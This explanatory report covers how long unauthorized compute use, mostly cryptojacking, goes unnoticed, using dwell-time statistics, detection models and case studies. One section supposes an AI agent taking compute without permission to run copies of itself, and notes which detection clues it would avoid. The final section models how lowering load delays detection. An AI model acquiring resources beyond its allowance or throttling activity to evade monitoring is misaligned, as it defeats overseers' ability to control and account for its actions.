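# How long unauthorized compute use goes unnoticed

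## Unauthorized compute use and the stages of noticing it

People sometimes run work on other people's computers without permission, and the owners take anywhere from minutes to years to notice. On 2 November 2025, intruders with stolen credentials began entering customer accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers over the internet, and using them to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that a digital-currency network rewards with coins. Amazon's monitoring detected the campaign the same day, according to The Hacker News (2025). A former employee of the e-commerce company Digital River mined on the company's AWS account for much longer, between December 2020 and May 2021, and cost it more than $45,000, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, reported in *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025). The announcement gives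 the dates of the mining but not when or how the company noticed it.

Unauthorized compute use means running any work on processors, or on a paid computing or AI service, without the permission of whoever owns or pays for it. Most recorded cases involve cryptocurrency mining because it turns processor time into money without the need to find customers. Mining on someone else's machine without permission is called cryptojacking.

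Unauthorized compute use was a legal concern before cryptocurrency existed. *Computer Crime* (1980), a law review article, listed the "theft of computer time" among the abuses that raised new legal questions. New York's offence of *Unauthorized use of a computer* (New York Penal Law, 2014) covers both using a computer and merely gaining access to it. *Section 502* of the California Penal Code (2024) is more specific. It counts computer time as a "computer service" and makes using such services without permission a separate offence from taking or copying data. Employees who use computer services outside the scope of their work are exempt from the computer-services offence if the use causes no injury or if its total value does not exceed $250.

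Both statutes apply to a person who acts "knowingly". The definition above depends only on whether permission existed, because software can run unapproved work that no person intended. It is also narrower than "resource hijacking", a term from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The catalogue's entry *Resource Hijacking* (2019) also covers selling a victim's network bandwidth and sending spam through a victim's messaging service.

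### How people take compute, who pays and who could notice

The simplest way to use compute without authorization is to run a program on someone else's existing machine. The owner's loss doesn't appear as an item on any invoice; *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes it as worn hardware and diverted processing power. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, which suits both cryptocurrency mining and AI.) Someone sitting at the machine might notice that it is slow. An administrator is more likely to notice the program, using telemetry (the records that systems produce about their own activity) and endpoint detection (security software that watches a computer's programs for signs of attack). A network team can check egress traffic, which is traffic leaving the network, for connections to a mining pool, a server through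 which many miners combine their work.

On shared platforms, it is less clear who pays. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found mining code in 43 AI applications that developers had published, 42 on Hugging Face and one on Replicate. The Replicate application offered to enlarge images but also ran a hidden miner, so a user who paid for the run also paid for the mining. Some of the others mined while the platform was still building the application, which put the load on the platform's own build machines and avoided the checks that apply once an application is running.

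An intruder who hijacks a cloud account can instead create new machines, up to the account's quota (the provider's limit on what a customer may rent). The customer gets the bill, and Microsoft has seen such attacks cost the targeted organisations more than $300,000 in fees. The customer's administrators could notice the new machines in the audit log, which records who created, changed or deleted what, and when. Its finance department could notice the charges on the invoice. Microsoft points out that a provider may be able to catch people who abuse free trials, but that a hijacked account is harder to spot because the intruder acts through a legitimate user. However, the provider can see activity across many customers, which no single victim can. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* reports that Amazon's engineers recognised the November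 2025 campaign when they found similar techniques across several accounts.

A thief can use compute without taking over a machine, by stealing an API key. Companies that sell access to AI models give each customer a key, a string of characters that a program sends to identify the customer's account. Anyone who has the key can use the model, and the provider charges the key's owner for each token, a small chunk of input or output text. Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before the theft was discovered and contained. Many providers set no limit on tokens and bill at the end of a cycle, so the owner may learn of the theft only after the charges are large. The requests run on the provider's processors, so the provider could see a sudden change in their number or origin, but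 a jump in usage can also mean that the customer's product is doing well.

A single incident can combine these routes. In November 2025 an intruder used one hijacked AWS account both to call AI models and to rent a GPU machine at $32.77 an hour, as Brucato and Clark (2026) describe in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*.

A user who diverts an allocation doesn't need to break in, because they already have a valid login and computer time granted for another purpose. Fox News' *NSF suspends researcher who misused supercomputers to mine bitcoins* describes a researcher who used more than $150,000 worth of supercomputing, funded by the US National Science Foundation, to make bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The funder pays for the diverted time, and other researchers presumably wait longer for their jobs to run. High load doesn't reveal the misuse, since a supercomputer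 is supposed to be busy. Operators are best placed to notice it if they practise compute accounting, which means matching every hour of processor use to an approved job and a responsible person. Even then, the user can offer an explanation. The researcher in this case said he had been running tests, but neither of the two universities involved had authorised them.

The last route is to rent machines under a false identity and never pay. The provider usually bears the loss. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, a man in Nebraska used several names and companies to obtain more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two providers between January and August 2021. A stolen identity can shift part of the loss to its real owner. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District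 of Washington, alleged in *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* that a defendant used a video-game developer's identity in a scheme that ran from October 2017 to February 2018, and that the developer's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud.

### Start, first signal, detection, containment

That last detail is why "noticing" needs more than one date. A case of unauthorized compute use has four stages.

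Misuse can be dated from when the intruder gets in or from when the unauthorized work begins. The choice hardly matters in cases like the November 2025 campaign, where AWS found miners running within ten minutes of the first access. But Microsoft has seen intruders obtain larger quotas up to a month before they created any machines, so in other cases it matters a lot.

The first signal is the first record or alert that could have revealed the misuse, whether or not anyone acted on it. It can come before any compute has been taken, as those quota increases did. People can also notice the signal and still not uncover the misuse. In the Nebraska case, the two providers asked their customer about questionable usage and mounting unpaid balances, and he deflected their questions. He told one of them that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once.

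Detection is the moment someone responsible recognises that misuse is taking place. An automated alert that nobody has read is still only a signal. Containment is the moment the misuse stops, which can be long after detection. The November 2025 intruders, for example, turned on a setting that blocks deletion of the machines they had created, so victims had to turn it off before they could remove them. Containment can also come before detection, since a spending cap may cut off a thief before anyone notices the theft.

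VERIS, a vocabulary that the telecoms company Verizon developed for recording security incidents, defines discovery and containment in much the same way. It defines the start as the point when an information asset was first compromised.

Dwell time, the figure that security companies publish most often, is the time from the start of an intrusion or misuse to its detection. It depends heavily on which dates are chosen for the start and the detection. Suppose an intruder steals an employee's password from a small company that rents cloud machines, and signs in from that employee's laptop, so the login records look normal.

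| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The intruder signs in | Start of the intrusion |
| 12 March | The provider grants a larger quota and emails a notice to a mailbox that nobody reads | First signal |
| 20 March | Ten GPU machines begin mining | Start of the compute use |
| 3 April | An accountant queries the March bill and an engineer recognises the misuse | Detection |
| 7 April | The engineer deletes the last machine and cancels the password | Containment |

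The dwell time, counted from the intrusion, is 32 days. The company had evidence for 22 days before it understood what was happening. The stolen machines ran for 18 days. All three figures are correct, but the cost depends only on the 18 days. At $32.77 an hour, the price in the case Brucato and Clark describe, ten machines would cost about $141,600 over that time, including about $31,500 for the four days after the company knew.

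Published averages also differ in their end points. IBM's 2026 figure of 247 days for data breaches runs to containment; SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) splits it into 183 days to identify a breach and 64 more to contain it. The median of 14 days in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) is a dwell time, which ends at detection. Because the 247-day and 14-day figures have different end points and cover different incidents, they are not directly comparable.

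### Why stolen compute leaves a growing trace

Someone who steals data copies it, and the original works as before. The theft may take minutes and leave a few lines in a log. A victim who finds those lines a year later can't undo the copying.

Processor time taken by an intruder is unavailable to the owner. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1496.001 Compute Hijacking* notes that some mining programs even shut down rival miners on the same machine to avoid sharing the processor. The unauthorized work draws power for as long as it runs. It also takes up capacity, and Microsoft warns that a victim can run short of machines for its own business. Rented machines also cost money by the hour, and the single machine in the Brucato and Clark case would have cost roughly $23,600 over a month if the intruder had left it on.

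The trace is also large compared with what the thief gets. The Digital River miner made a little over $7,000 while running up charges of more than $45,000, or about six dollars in charges for each dollar of coins. The ratio was about three and a half to one in the Nebraska case and at least fifteen to one on the supercomputers. Microsoft says that mining in the cloud is unprofitable for anyone who has to pay for the compute. A miner who wants a substantial income therefore has to leave someone else with a much larger bill.

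A spending alert can catch heavy unauthorized use within hours but miss light use indefinitely. Suppose a customer sets an alert at $1,000 of unexplained spending per month. One machine at $32.77 an hour triggers it in about 31 hours, and ten machines trigger it in about three. A job that costs ten cents an hour comes to $72 over a 30-day month and never triggers it. If the victim owns the machine, there may be no bill to set an alert on, only a somewhat higher electricity reading. The amount stolen per day therefore matters at least as much as the total, and a thief can go unnoticed for longer by taking less each day. The useful measure is the detection rate, which is the chance per day that misuse still running is detected (statisticians call it a hazard rate). Heavier use should generally raise it.

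Late detection also helps more against compute theft than against data theft, because stopping a miner on day 100 saves all the compute it would have used from day 101 on.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands and using tools over many steps. It needs processors the whole time it works, because the model itself runs on them. Unit 42 observes that long exchanges with a language model can consume enormous amounts of a provider's computing resources. An agent needs more processors to run a second copy of itself or to do more work in the same time. If it doesn't have permission to use more, it has to take compute in one of the ways people already do, such as using a key it found or creating machines in an account it can reach.

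The closest human parallel for many agents is probably the researcher with the supercomputer allocation. An agent that a company runs on its own machines has valid credentials and works where heavy processor use is normal, so its login and its load might not look strange. Its extra work would still draw power, fill capacity and add to any bill. But there might be no connection to a mining pool, which is one of the best clues in the human cases. Microsoft treats a connection from a rented machine to any mining pool as a strong indication of compromise. An agent that wanted processors to run more copies of itself would have no reason to make one.

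## How dwell time is measured and what the figures miss

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that organisations hire to investigate break-ins, has dwell-time figures going back to 2011. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the targeted attacks the company investigated in 2025. Their median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024.

Dwell time is counted from the earliest trace of the intruder that investigators can find in the surviving records after the intrusion is detected. The break-in itself may have happened earlier, and SecurityWeek, a trade news site, accordingly calls the start the "assumed initial intrusion". Evidence of an intrusion often exists well before anyone understands it. According to Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report*, investigators looking back at an attack often find the evidence in the logs, but during the attack the victim's staff had to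 piece it together from several disconnected systems.

The count stops when the victim learns of the intrusion. In 2025 the victim noticed first in 52% of cases, for example through an alert from its own security software. An outside party, such as the police or a security company, told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did in the other 14%, typically with a ransom note. The median dwell time was 9 days when the victim noticed first, 26 when an outside party told the victim and 7 when the attacker did. If the police watch an attacker's server for a month before telling the victim, that month counts as dwell time even though the police already knew about the intrusion.

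The jump Mandiant reports in the median for external notifications, from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, seems to reflect a change in grouping rather than in how fast outsiders notice intrusions. The 11 comes from a series that counts attackers' ransom notes as external notifications. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives separate 2024 medians of 26 days for outside parties and 5 for attackers, and these hardly changed in 2025, when they were 26 and 7. The 25 probably leaves out ransom notes, because otherwise nearly every attacker-announced case that took more than 7 days would also have to have taken more than 25. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median mainly to espionage and to North Korean IT workers hired under false identities.

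### The fall from 416 days to 14

| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Victim noticed first (days) | Someone else told the victim (days) | Share of cases the victim noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
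| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

These are Mandiant's own medians, and its reporting years don't always match calendar years. According to *M-Trends 2022* (Kutscher, 2022), the 2020 figure covers October 2019 to September 2020, and the 2021 figure covers the fifteen months from October 2020 to December 2021.

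The overall median dwell time is about a thirtieth of what it was in 2011. Victims detected about the same share of intrusions themselves in 2025 (52%) as in 2016 (53%), but both victims and outsiders now tend to notice intrusions much sooner. This is partly because detection has improved and partly because the kind of attack that Mandiant's clients suffer has changed.

### Why ransomware lowers the median

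Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them, so they have to reveal the attack to get paid. When the victim learns of the intrusion from a ransom note, the dwell time mostly reflects how long the attacker took to prepare.

The effect was clearest in 2020. SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* reports that ransomware grew from 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2019 to 25% in 2020, while the overall median fell from 56 days to 24. The 2020 median was 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for everything else.

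If ransomware intrusions are found sooner than the median case, median dwell time falls as ransomware makes up a larger share of intrusions, even if nobody gets better at finding the rest. As a simplified example, take 100 intrusions ranked from shortest dwell time to longest, with every ransomware case below the median. If 14 are ransomware, the 50th case is the 36th of the other 86, which is their 42nd percentile. If 25 are ransomware, the 50th case is the 25th of the other 75, which is their 33rd percentile.

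Regional figures for 2020 fit this explanation. In the Americas, where more than 27% of cases involved ransomware, the median dwell time fell from 60 days to 17. In the Asia-Pacific region, ransomware cases declined and the median rose from 54 days to 76. The pattern was similar in 2023, when the global median fell from 16 days to 10 and the ransomware share rose from 18% to 23%, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

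Still, ransomware doesn't explain the whole fall. Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises* reports that the median dwell time for other intrusions dropped from 45 days in 2020 to 36 in 2021. By 2025 it was between 8 and 30 days, since victims learned of 40.5% of the non-ransomware cases within a week and 59.2% within 30 days. Ransomware also lowers the overall median less than it did, since it made up only 13% of the 2025 cases and had a median of 9 days.

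The non-ransomware cases are the better comparison for unauthorized compute use, because an attacker who mines cryptocurrency earns money only until someone stops the mining and has no reason to send a ransom note. The comparison is still imperfect, because attackers announced themselves in 10% of the non-ransomware cases too, presumably mostly to demand money for stolen data.

### The median and the long cases

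The median dwell time is also a poor guide to the total loss when intruders use compute at a steady rate. The total then depends on the mean dwell time, which a few very long cases can raise far above the median.

Mandiant publishes the distribution of dwell times but not a mean for all its cases. Of the 2025 cases, 41.5% lasted a week or less, 20.1% lasted 8 to 30 days, and 26.7% lasted from 31 days to six months. Another 5.6% lasted between six months and a year, 5.8% between one and five years, and 0.2% more than five years. Assigning every case the shortest duration in its band, with the first band counted as zero days, gives a mean of about 45 days, three times the median. The 11.6% of cases that lasted over six months account for more than three quarters of the days in that calculation. The actual mean must be higher, perhaps much higher, because few cases are at the bottom of their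 band.

### Intrusions that nobody detects

Every case in these figures has a detection date, so intrusions that nobody found are missing. The size of the resulting error depends on how many intrusions went undetected.

Suppose a share p of intrusions is never detected. If all intrusions are ranked by time to detection, with the undetected ones last, the median is the time by which half of all intrusions have been detected. Detected cases make up only 1 − p of the total, so that half amounts to 0.5/(1 − p) of the detected cases. With p = 0.3, this is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, so the median of all intrusions is the 71st percentile of the detected ones rather than the 50th.

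Applied to Mandiant's 2025 distribution, the formula gives these results:

| Share never detected | Percentile of the detected cases | Median of all intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50th | 14 days |
| 10% | 56th | 8 to 30 days |
| 20% | 62nd to 63rd | just over a month |
| 30% | 71st | one to six months |
| 40% | 83rd | one to six months |
| 50% | 100th | the longest detected case |

If more than half of all intrusions are never detected, the median dwell time has no finite value. Nobody knows the true share because undetected intrusions can't be counted, but a fairly modest share is enough to raise the median from two weeks to more than a month.

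The formula treats an undetected intrusion as one that never ends. This is appropriate for measuring how long an owner takes to notice, but not for estimating how much compute intruders took, because an undetected miner may have stopped after a weekend.

### Growing numbers of incidents

A second error arises when the number of incidents is growing, even if every incident eventually comes to light. Recent incidents then outnumber old ones, and the recent ones already known must be those that were detected quickly.

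Suppose that the detection rate is L per day for every intrusion still running. Dwell times then follow an exponential distribution, with density L·e^(−Lt) at t days and a mean of 1/L. Suppose also that the number of new intrusions per day grows at a continuous rate r. The cases detected today after a dwell time of t began t days ago, when new intrusions were fewer by a factor of e^(−rt). Their share of today's detections is therefore proportional to

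e^(−rt) × L·e^(−Lt) = L·e^(−(L+r)t).

This again has the shape of an exponential distribution, but with rate L + r instead of L, so the mean dwell time among cases detected today is 1/(L + r).

If the detection rate is a constant 0.005 a day, the true mean dwell time is 200 days. If incidents also double every year, the growth rate r is ln 2/365, or about 0.0019 a day. The mean dwell time among cases detected today is then 1/(0.005 + 0.0019), or about 145 days. The median falls in the same proportion, from 139 days to about 100.

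Growth in incidents has little effect on the measured mean when detection is fast. If incidents double every year, a true mean of 10 days appears as 9.8, but a true mean of 1,000 days appears as about 345. A decline in incidents makes the measured mean too high. If incidents halve every year, r is negative and a true mean of 200 days appears as about 322, because old cases make up a larger share of discoveries. A slowdown in attacks could therefore look like slower detection.

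A single constant detection rate is clearly too simple for Mandiant's data. With a constant rate and a median of 14 days, only about one intrusion in 8,000 would last longer than six months, but 11.6% of the 2025 cases did. Either intrusions differ a great deal in how easy they are to detect, or the detection rate drops once an intruder has survived the first few days, and both may well be true. If the cases are a mixture of easy and hard ones to detect, the formula applies to each group separately, and growth distorts the figures most for the group that is hardest to detect.

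The figures probably understate dwell time most for new kinds of misuse. A technique that thieves invented two years ago can't yet have produced a three-year case, however slow its victims are to notice.

### Records that don't reach back far enough

Investigators can't date an intrusion to earlier than their surviving evidence. Mandiant reports that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, though some keep them for 360. Endpoint detection tools often retain alerts for 180 days or more, but the detailed activity records behind those alerts typically last only 7 to 30 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) warns that with 90-day retention, victims of intrusions lasting a year or more can't tell how the attacker got in.

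If an intrusion began 200 days before detection and the company keeps logs for only 90 days, investigators will date it to at most 90 days before detection unless older evidence survives. This has little effect on a median of 14 days, since a 200-day case recorded as 90 days still falls in the upper half, but it lowers the mean and hides some of the longest cases. The median is too low only if records last for less time than the median, which could happen at a victim with only a week of endpoint records.

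Intruders also remove traces of their activity, which Mandiant saw in 24.8% of the 2025 investigations. Some delete entries from login records or change the dates on files, so an investigator may date the start of an intrusion too late even where the logs should reach back far enough. Stolen cloud compute may be easier to date than other intrusions, because a company is likely to keep its invoices longer than its security logs, and an intruder in the cloud account can't edit the finance department's copies.

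### Who calls the investigators

An intrusion enters Mandiant's figures only if somebody detects it and thinks it serious enough to hire outside help. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 selects its cases in much the same way. Its *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 750 incidents, each of which had escalated until the client's security team asked for help.

Published dwell times leave out cases where an administrator finds a miner and deletes it the same afternoon, with no need to call in outside investigators. This makes the figures too high as a guide to compute theft in general. They also leave out companies that never look for miners and so never call investigators, which makes the figures too low. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

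Figures from the security company Sophos show how much median dwell time can depend on which clients and attacks are included. Sophos' *Adversaries Spend More than 250 Hours Undetected in Target Networks on Average* (2021) gives a median of 11 days for 2020, less than half Mandiant's 24 for roughly the same period. But ransomware featured in 81% of the Sophos incidents, against 25% of Mandiant's. For the 2025 edition of its report, Sophos combined its incident-response cases with those of clients who pay it to monitor their systems continuously, and the median came to 2 days. Black Hat MEA's *Detection at dusk* (2025) also gives the medians for the incident-response cases alone: 7 days overall, 4 for ransomware and 11.5 for other attacks.

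Unit 42's definition of dwell time is very close to Mandiant's. Palo Alto Networks' *Today's Attack Trends* (2024) explains that Unit 42 counts from the earliest evidence of an attacker's presence to detection. Unit 42's median fell from 26.5 days in 2021 to 13 in 2023 and 7 in 2024, while Mandiant's rose from 10 days in 2023 to 11 in 2024. Since the definitions are so similar, the most likely explanation is that the two firms have different clients and see different attackers. A change of a few days in either series is therefore weak evidence about organisations in general.

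IBM reports a mean of 183 days to identify a data breach, while Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 14 days. Comparing means narrows the gap, since Mandiant's mean is at least 45 days. The remaining difference may come from the different incidents they cover.

None of the medians quoted here is specific to unauthorized compute use. The Unit 42 and Sophos figures at most separate ransomware from other attacks. IBM's figures cover data breaches, so they presumably exclude an intruder who mined cryptocurrency but copied no data. Mandiant comes closest, because it labels its cases with MITRE ATT&CK techniques and found resource hijacking in 1.5% of its 2025 investigations, but it gives no dwell time for those cases. The percentages in Mandiant's list of techniques rise in steps of about 0.24 points, which implies roughly 410 investigations in all. The 1.5% would then be about six cases, too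 few for a useful median.

Miners have affected Mandiant's figures in another way, though. In a quarter of the investigations for *M-Trends 2022*, the company found more than one group of attackers in the same environment. Kutscher mentions a criminal group whose coin miners led to the discovery of two state-backed groups in the same systems. The dwell time recorded for those two groups depended partly on when someone noticed the criminal group's miners.

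## Hidden mining on machines already running

Many cryptojackers mine on computers that the victim already owns or rents instead of creating new ones in a cloud account. The victim gets no unusual invoice, so the delay in detection depends on how soon someone notices what the machine is doing.

### From break-in to payout

Attackers often find a way in by scanning the internet for machines with weak passwords or known flaws. *Hackers Abuse Microsoft SQL Servers to Deploy Monero Miner and Gh0st RAT* (Ahmed, 2026) describes attackers who target database servers with weak passwords. AI software has become a target too. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most of the servers in that botnet (a network of hijacked machines) were running AI tools such as Ollama and LiteLLM.

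Next the attacker installs a mining program, often XMRig, which is free and also has legitimate users. The attacker then has to keep it running. CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes intruders who excluded the whole C: drive from antivirus scans and scheduled one of their own files to run every day.

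The miner then connects to a mining pool and gives a wallet address, which works like an account number for receiving coins. The pool sends the miner pieces of a calculation, and the miner sends back results for as long as it runs. When the pool earns a reward, it divides the coins in proportion to each participant's work and pays the attacker's share into the wallet. Attackers usually mine Monero because ordinary processors can still mine it profitably and its payments are hard to trace.

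### What changes when the bill doesn't

A company that owns a server has already paid for it, and one that rents a server at a flat monthly price pays the same whether the processor is busy or idle. But mining raises the processor load, which increases heat and power use. The machine also keeps a connection open to the mining pool, or to a relay that hides the pool.

Hidden mining raises the electricity bill, but the increase can be too small to notice. If mining adds 100 watts to a server's consumption, the server uses an extra 72 kilowatt-hours over a 30-day month, which costs about $11 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

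People can also see the load and misread it. On 26 February 2024 a member of a university physics lab created a test account on one of the lab's computers. Pooyan (2024, *Malware incident*) found from the login records that an attacker got into the account about ten hours later. Pooyan noticed the high processor load the next day, but the miner was using the name of a normal Linux memory process, so Pooyan adjusted the memory settings. When the process kept coming back after being stopped, Pooyan searched online for the symptoms, found a description of the miner, and removed the miner on 29 February. The dwell time was about two and a half days, although Pooyan had noticed the load within roughly a day.

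### How long campaigns last

Many pools publish how much they have paid each wallet, so researchers can follow a mining operation for years without access to any victim's machine. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) started with 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, of which about 1.2 million were miners or their supporting files. They extracted wallet addresses by inspecting the programs and watching them run in a test environment. They grouped samples into one campaign if they shared a wallet, a download server or certain other infrastructure. The pools' records showed that 2,235 Monero campaigns had received about 741,000 coins in total, worth roughly $58 million.

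| Coins mined | Campaigns | Active 0 years | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,013 | 70% | 28% | 2% | under 1% | 0% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 11% | 58% | 25% | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 2% | 42% | 40% | 8% | 9% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 0% | 7% | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| All | 2,235 | 63% | 30% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

The bottom row combines the four groups because the paper's own totals for these lifetimes seem to leave out every campaign that mined 100 coins or more.

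About 94% of the campaigns lasted less than two years, but eight of the fifteen biggest earners lasted about four. Part of this difference arises because longer campaigns have more time to earn. The lifetimes are also short partly because the data end in April 2019. Nearly half of the campaigns began in 2018, so they were tracked for at most 16 months.

A campaign can end without its victims ever detecting it. On 6 April 2018 Monero changed its mining algorithm, and mining software that wasn't updated could no longer earn coins. Five of the ten largest campaigns ended that month, and only 28% of all campaigns were active afterwards, though some of the rest had presumably stopped earlier for other reasons. Outdated software may have kept using victims' processors without earning anything, which payment records wouldn't show.

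The most profitable campaign, which Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil named Freebuf, began in June 2016 and was still active in April 2019, earning about $20 million in those 34 months. The researchers found it by tracing wallets and connections in the malware samples, without any report from a victim. In September 2018 they gave the wallet addresses to the largest pools. Pools banned two of the wallets the following month, and the operator moved to another pool.

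Researchers can find a campaign sooner if it attacks a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attackers. Akamai's *The Nansh0u Campaign* describes how three attacks on honeypots in early April led researchers to a campaign dating back to at least 26 February. It had been hitting more than 700 new victims a day for about five weeks.

### How long one machine stays infected

A campaign can last for years even if each victim removes the miner within days, as long as the attacker keeps finding new machines. Measuring how long a miner goes unnoticed on a single machine requires records from the victim or the attacker, which researchers seldom have.

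*The Vollgar Campaign* (Harpaz, 2020) draws on the attacker's own log files. The campaign broke into database servers by guessing passwords. It first appeared at the researchers' honeypots in May 2018, but they began to watch it closely only after a peak in attacks in December 2019. By April 2020 it was almost two years old and infecting around 3,000 machines a day. Yet about 60% of the infections were short (up to two days, according to Packet Storm's *A Crypto Mining Botnet Has Been Hijacking MSSQL Servers*). Almost 20% lasted more than a week, and some of those more than two weeks.

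As with Mandiant's figures, a single constant detection rate can't explain both numbers. If 60% of infections end within two days at a constant rate, only about 4% should last longer than a week. Harpaz thinks that in the long cases, either the malware hides well from security software or the servers have none.

Even these figures are only a rough guide to dwell time, because an infection can end without being detected. Someone may switch the server off, or a rival attacker may remove the miner, as Vollgar does to its competitors.

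The perfctl malware had been attacking Linux servers for three to four years before Aqua Security's *perfctl* described it in detail. Aqua's researchers found it when it attacked one of their honeypots, then found posts from victims on forums in many languages. The victims had noticed that something was using up their processors, but Aqua's chief researcher recalls in Dark Reading's *Near-'perfctl' Fileless Malware Targets Millions of Linux Servers* that they couldn't get rid of it. The three to four years are therefore the age of the campaign, and nobody knows the typical dwell time on one server.

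perfctl is hard to remove partly because it stops mining when someone logs in and resumes when the server is idle. An administrator who logs in to find out why the server is slow will therefore find it running normally. The malware also installs a rootkit (software that hides files and programs) and replaces the standard tool for listing running programs with a version that leaves the miner out. That requires root access, which means full control of the machine. SANS Internet Storm Center's *From Perfctl to InfoStealer* describes a test without root access, in which the rootkit didn't work and the perfctl process was visible.

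In a federal agency case that CISA describes, network traffic rather than processor load led to detection. The intruders, whom CISA and the FBI believe the Iranian government sponsored, broke in and installed XMRig in February 2022. In April, CISA reviewed records from the intrusion detection system it runs for federal agencies and found traffic to an address already linked to such attacks. The intrusion had therefore gone unnoticed for between one and three months. Containment may have come much later, since CISA's team worked on site from mid-June to mid-July.

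### The break-ins at European supercomputer centres

In May 2020 several European supercomputer centres cut off access to their machines after discovering intruders, and news reports said the attackers were mining cryptocurrency. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) gives some evidence for this. It reports that the security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, described a group using stolen logins to move between academic data centres and mine Monero. In one case the miner ran only at night, according to The Cyber Post.

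However, it's doubtful that anyone mined on the best-known machines. EGI (2020) said mining malware had affected the facilities only "in some instances", and the University of Edinburgh said reports of mining on its ARCHER supercomputer were incorrect. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), the director of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich called mining an unproven hypothesis and said his staff would immediately notice a sudden rise in power use. That is a good argument against heavy mining on idle processors, but a weaker one against mining that takes the place of other jobs on a busy machine, since total power use might hardly change.

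The time the intruders spent inside varied widely. According to Defense Mirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked* (2020), the attacks on Freiburg's NEMO cluster may have begun on 9 January, about four months before the centres began to shut down access.

The University of Bath was quicker. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026), who led the response there, dates the start of the attack on the university's Balena machine to 3 May. Late on 11 May, a manager forwarded an email about problems at ARCHER. By the following night, the team had concluded that intruders had got into Balena through a user's account. They took the machine offline on 13 May, ten days after the attack began and less than two days after the outside warning.

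Neither case is good evidence of how long anyone mined. Davenport doubts mining was the motive and suspects it may have been camouflage. At least at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, researchers probably lost more computing time to the response than to the intruders. KIT (2020) reported that two supercomputers there went offline in mid-May and returned in mid-June.

### Earning more or staying hidden

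One machine earns a miner very little. A pool operator told Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil that the two banned Freebuf wallets had received coins mined from 5,352 and 8,099 internet addresses. The wallets had earned 362.6 and 1,283.7 coins. At the study's average price of $54 a coin, this comes to about $19,600 and $69,300, or $3.70 and $8.60 per address over the whole time the wallets were in use. Earnings per machine could differ somewhat, because several computers can share an address and one computer's address can change. Earnings also depend heavily on the price of the coin. Kaspersky, a security company, puts Monero at around $10 in 2017 and $542 at its peak in January 2018.

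An attacker who wants a substantial income from hidden mining needs thousands of machines, so losing any one of them matters little. The attacker's income depends on the average amount each machine earns before someone stops the miner.

Suppose a miner uses a share s of the processor and would earn y dollars a day at full load. Let h(s) be the detection rate at that load, and assume that detection ends the mining. With a constant rate, the miner runs for an average of 1/h(s) days, so the expected earnings per machine are

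s × y / h(s).

A miner who halves the load earns the same in total before being caught if the detection rate also halves, and more if it falls by more than half.

For example, suppose the detection rate at full load is 0.5 per day. The miner then lasts two days on average and earns 2y, where y is one day's earnings at full load. If it runs at a quarter of the load and the detection rate drops to 0.05 per day, it lasts 20 days on average and earns 5y. But if the rate drops only to 0.2, it lasts five days and earns 1.25y. The victim's loss of processor time changes in the same proportion, so running at a lower load can increase the total loss.

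Attackers behave as if the detection rate rises steeply with load. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, says attackers usually try to limit how much of the processor their miners use. Many miners run only when the machine is otherwise idle. Similarly, perfctl stops when someone logs in, losing some mining time to avoid running when a person is most likely to look.

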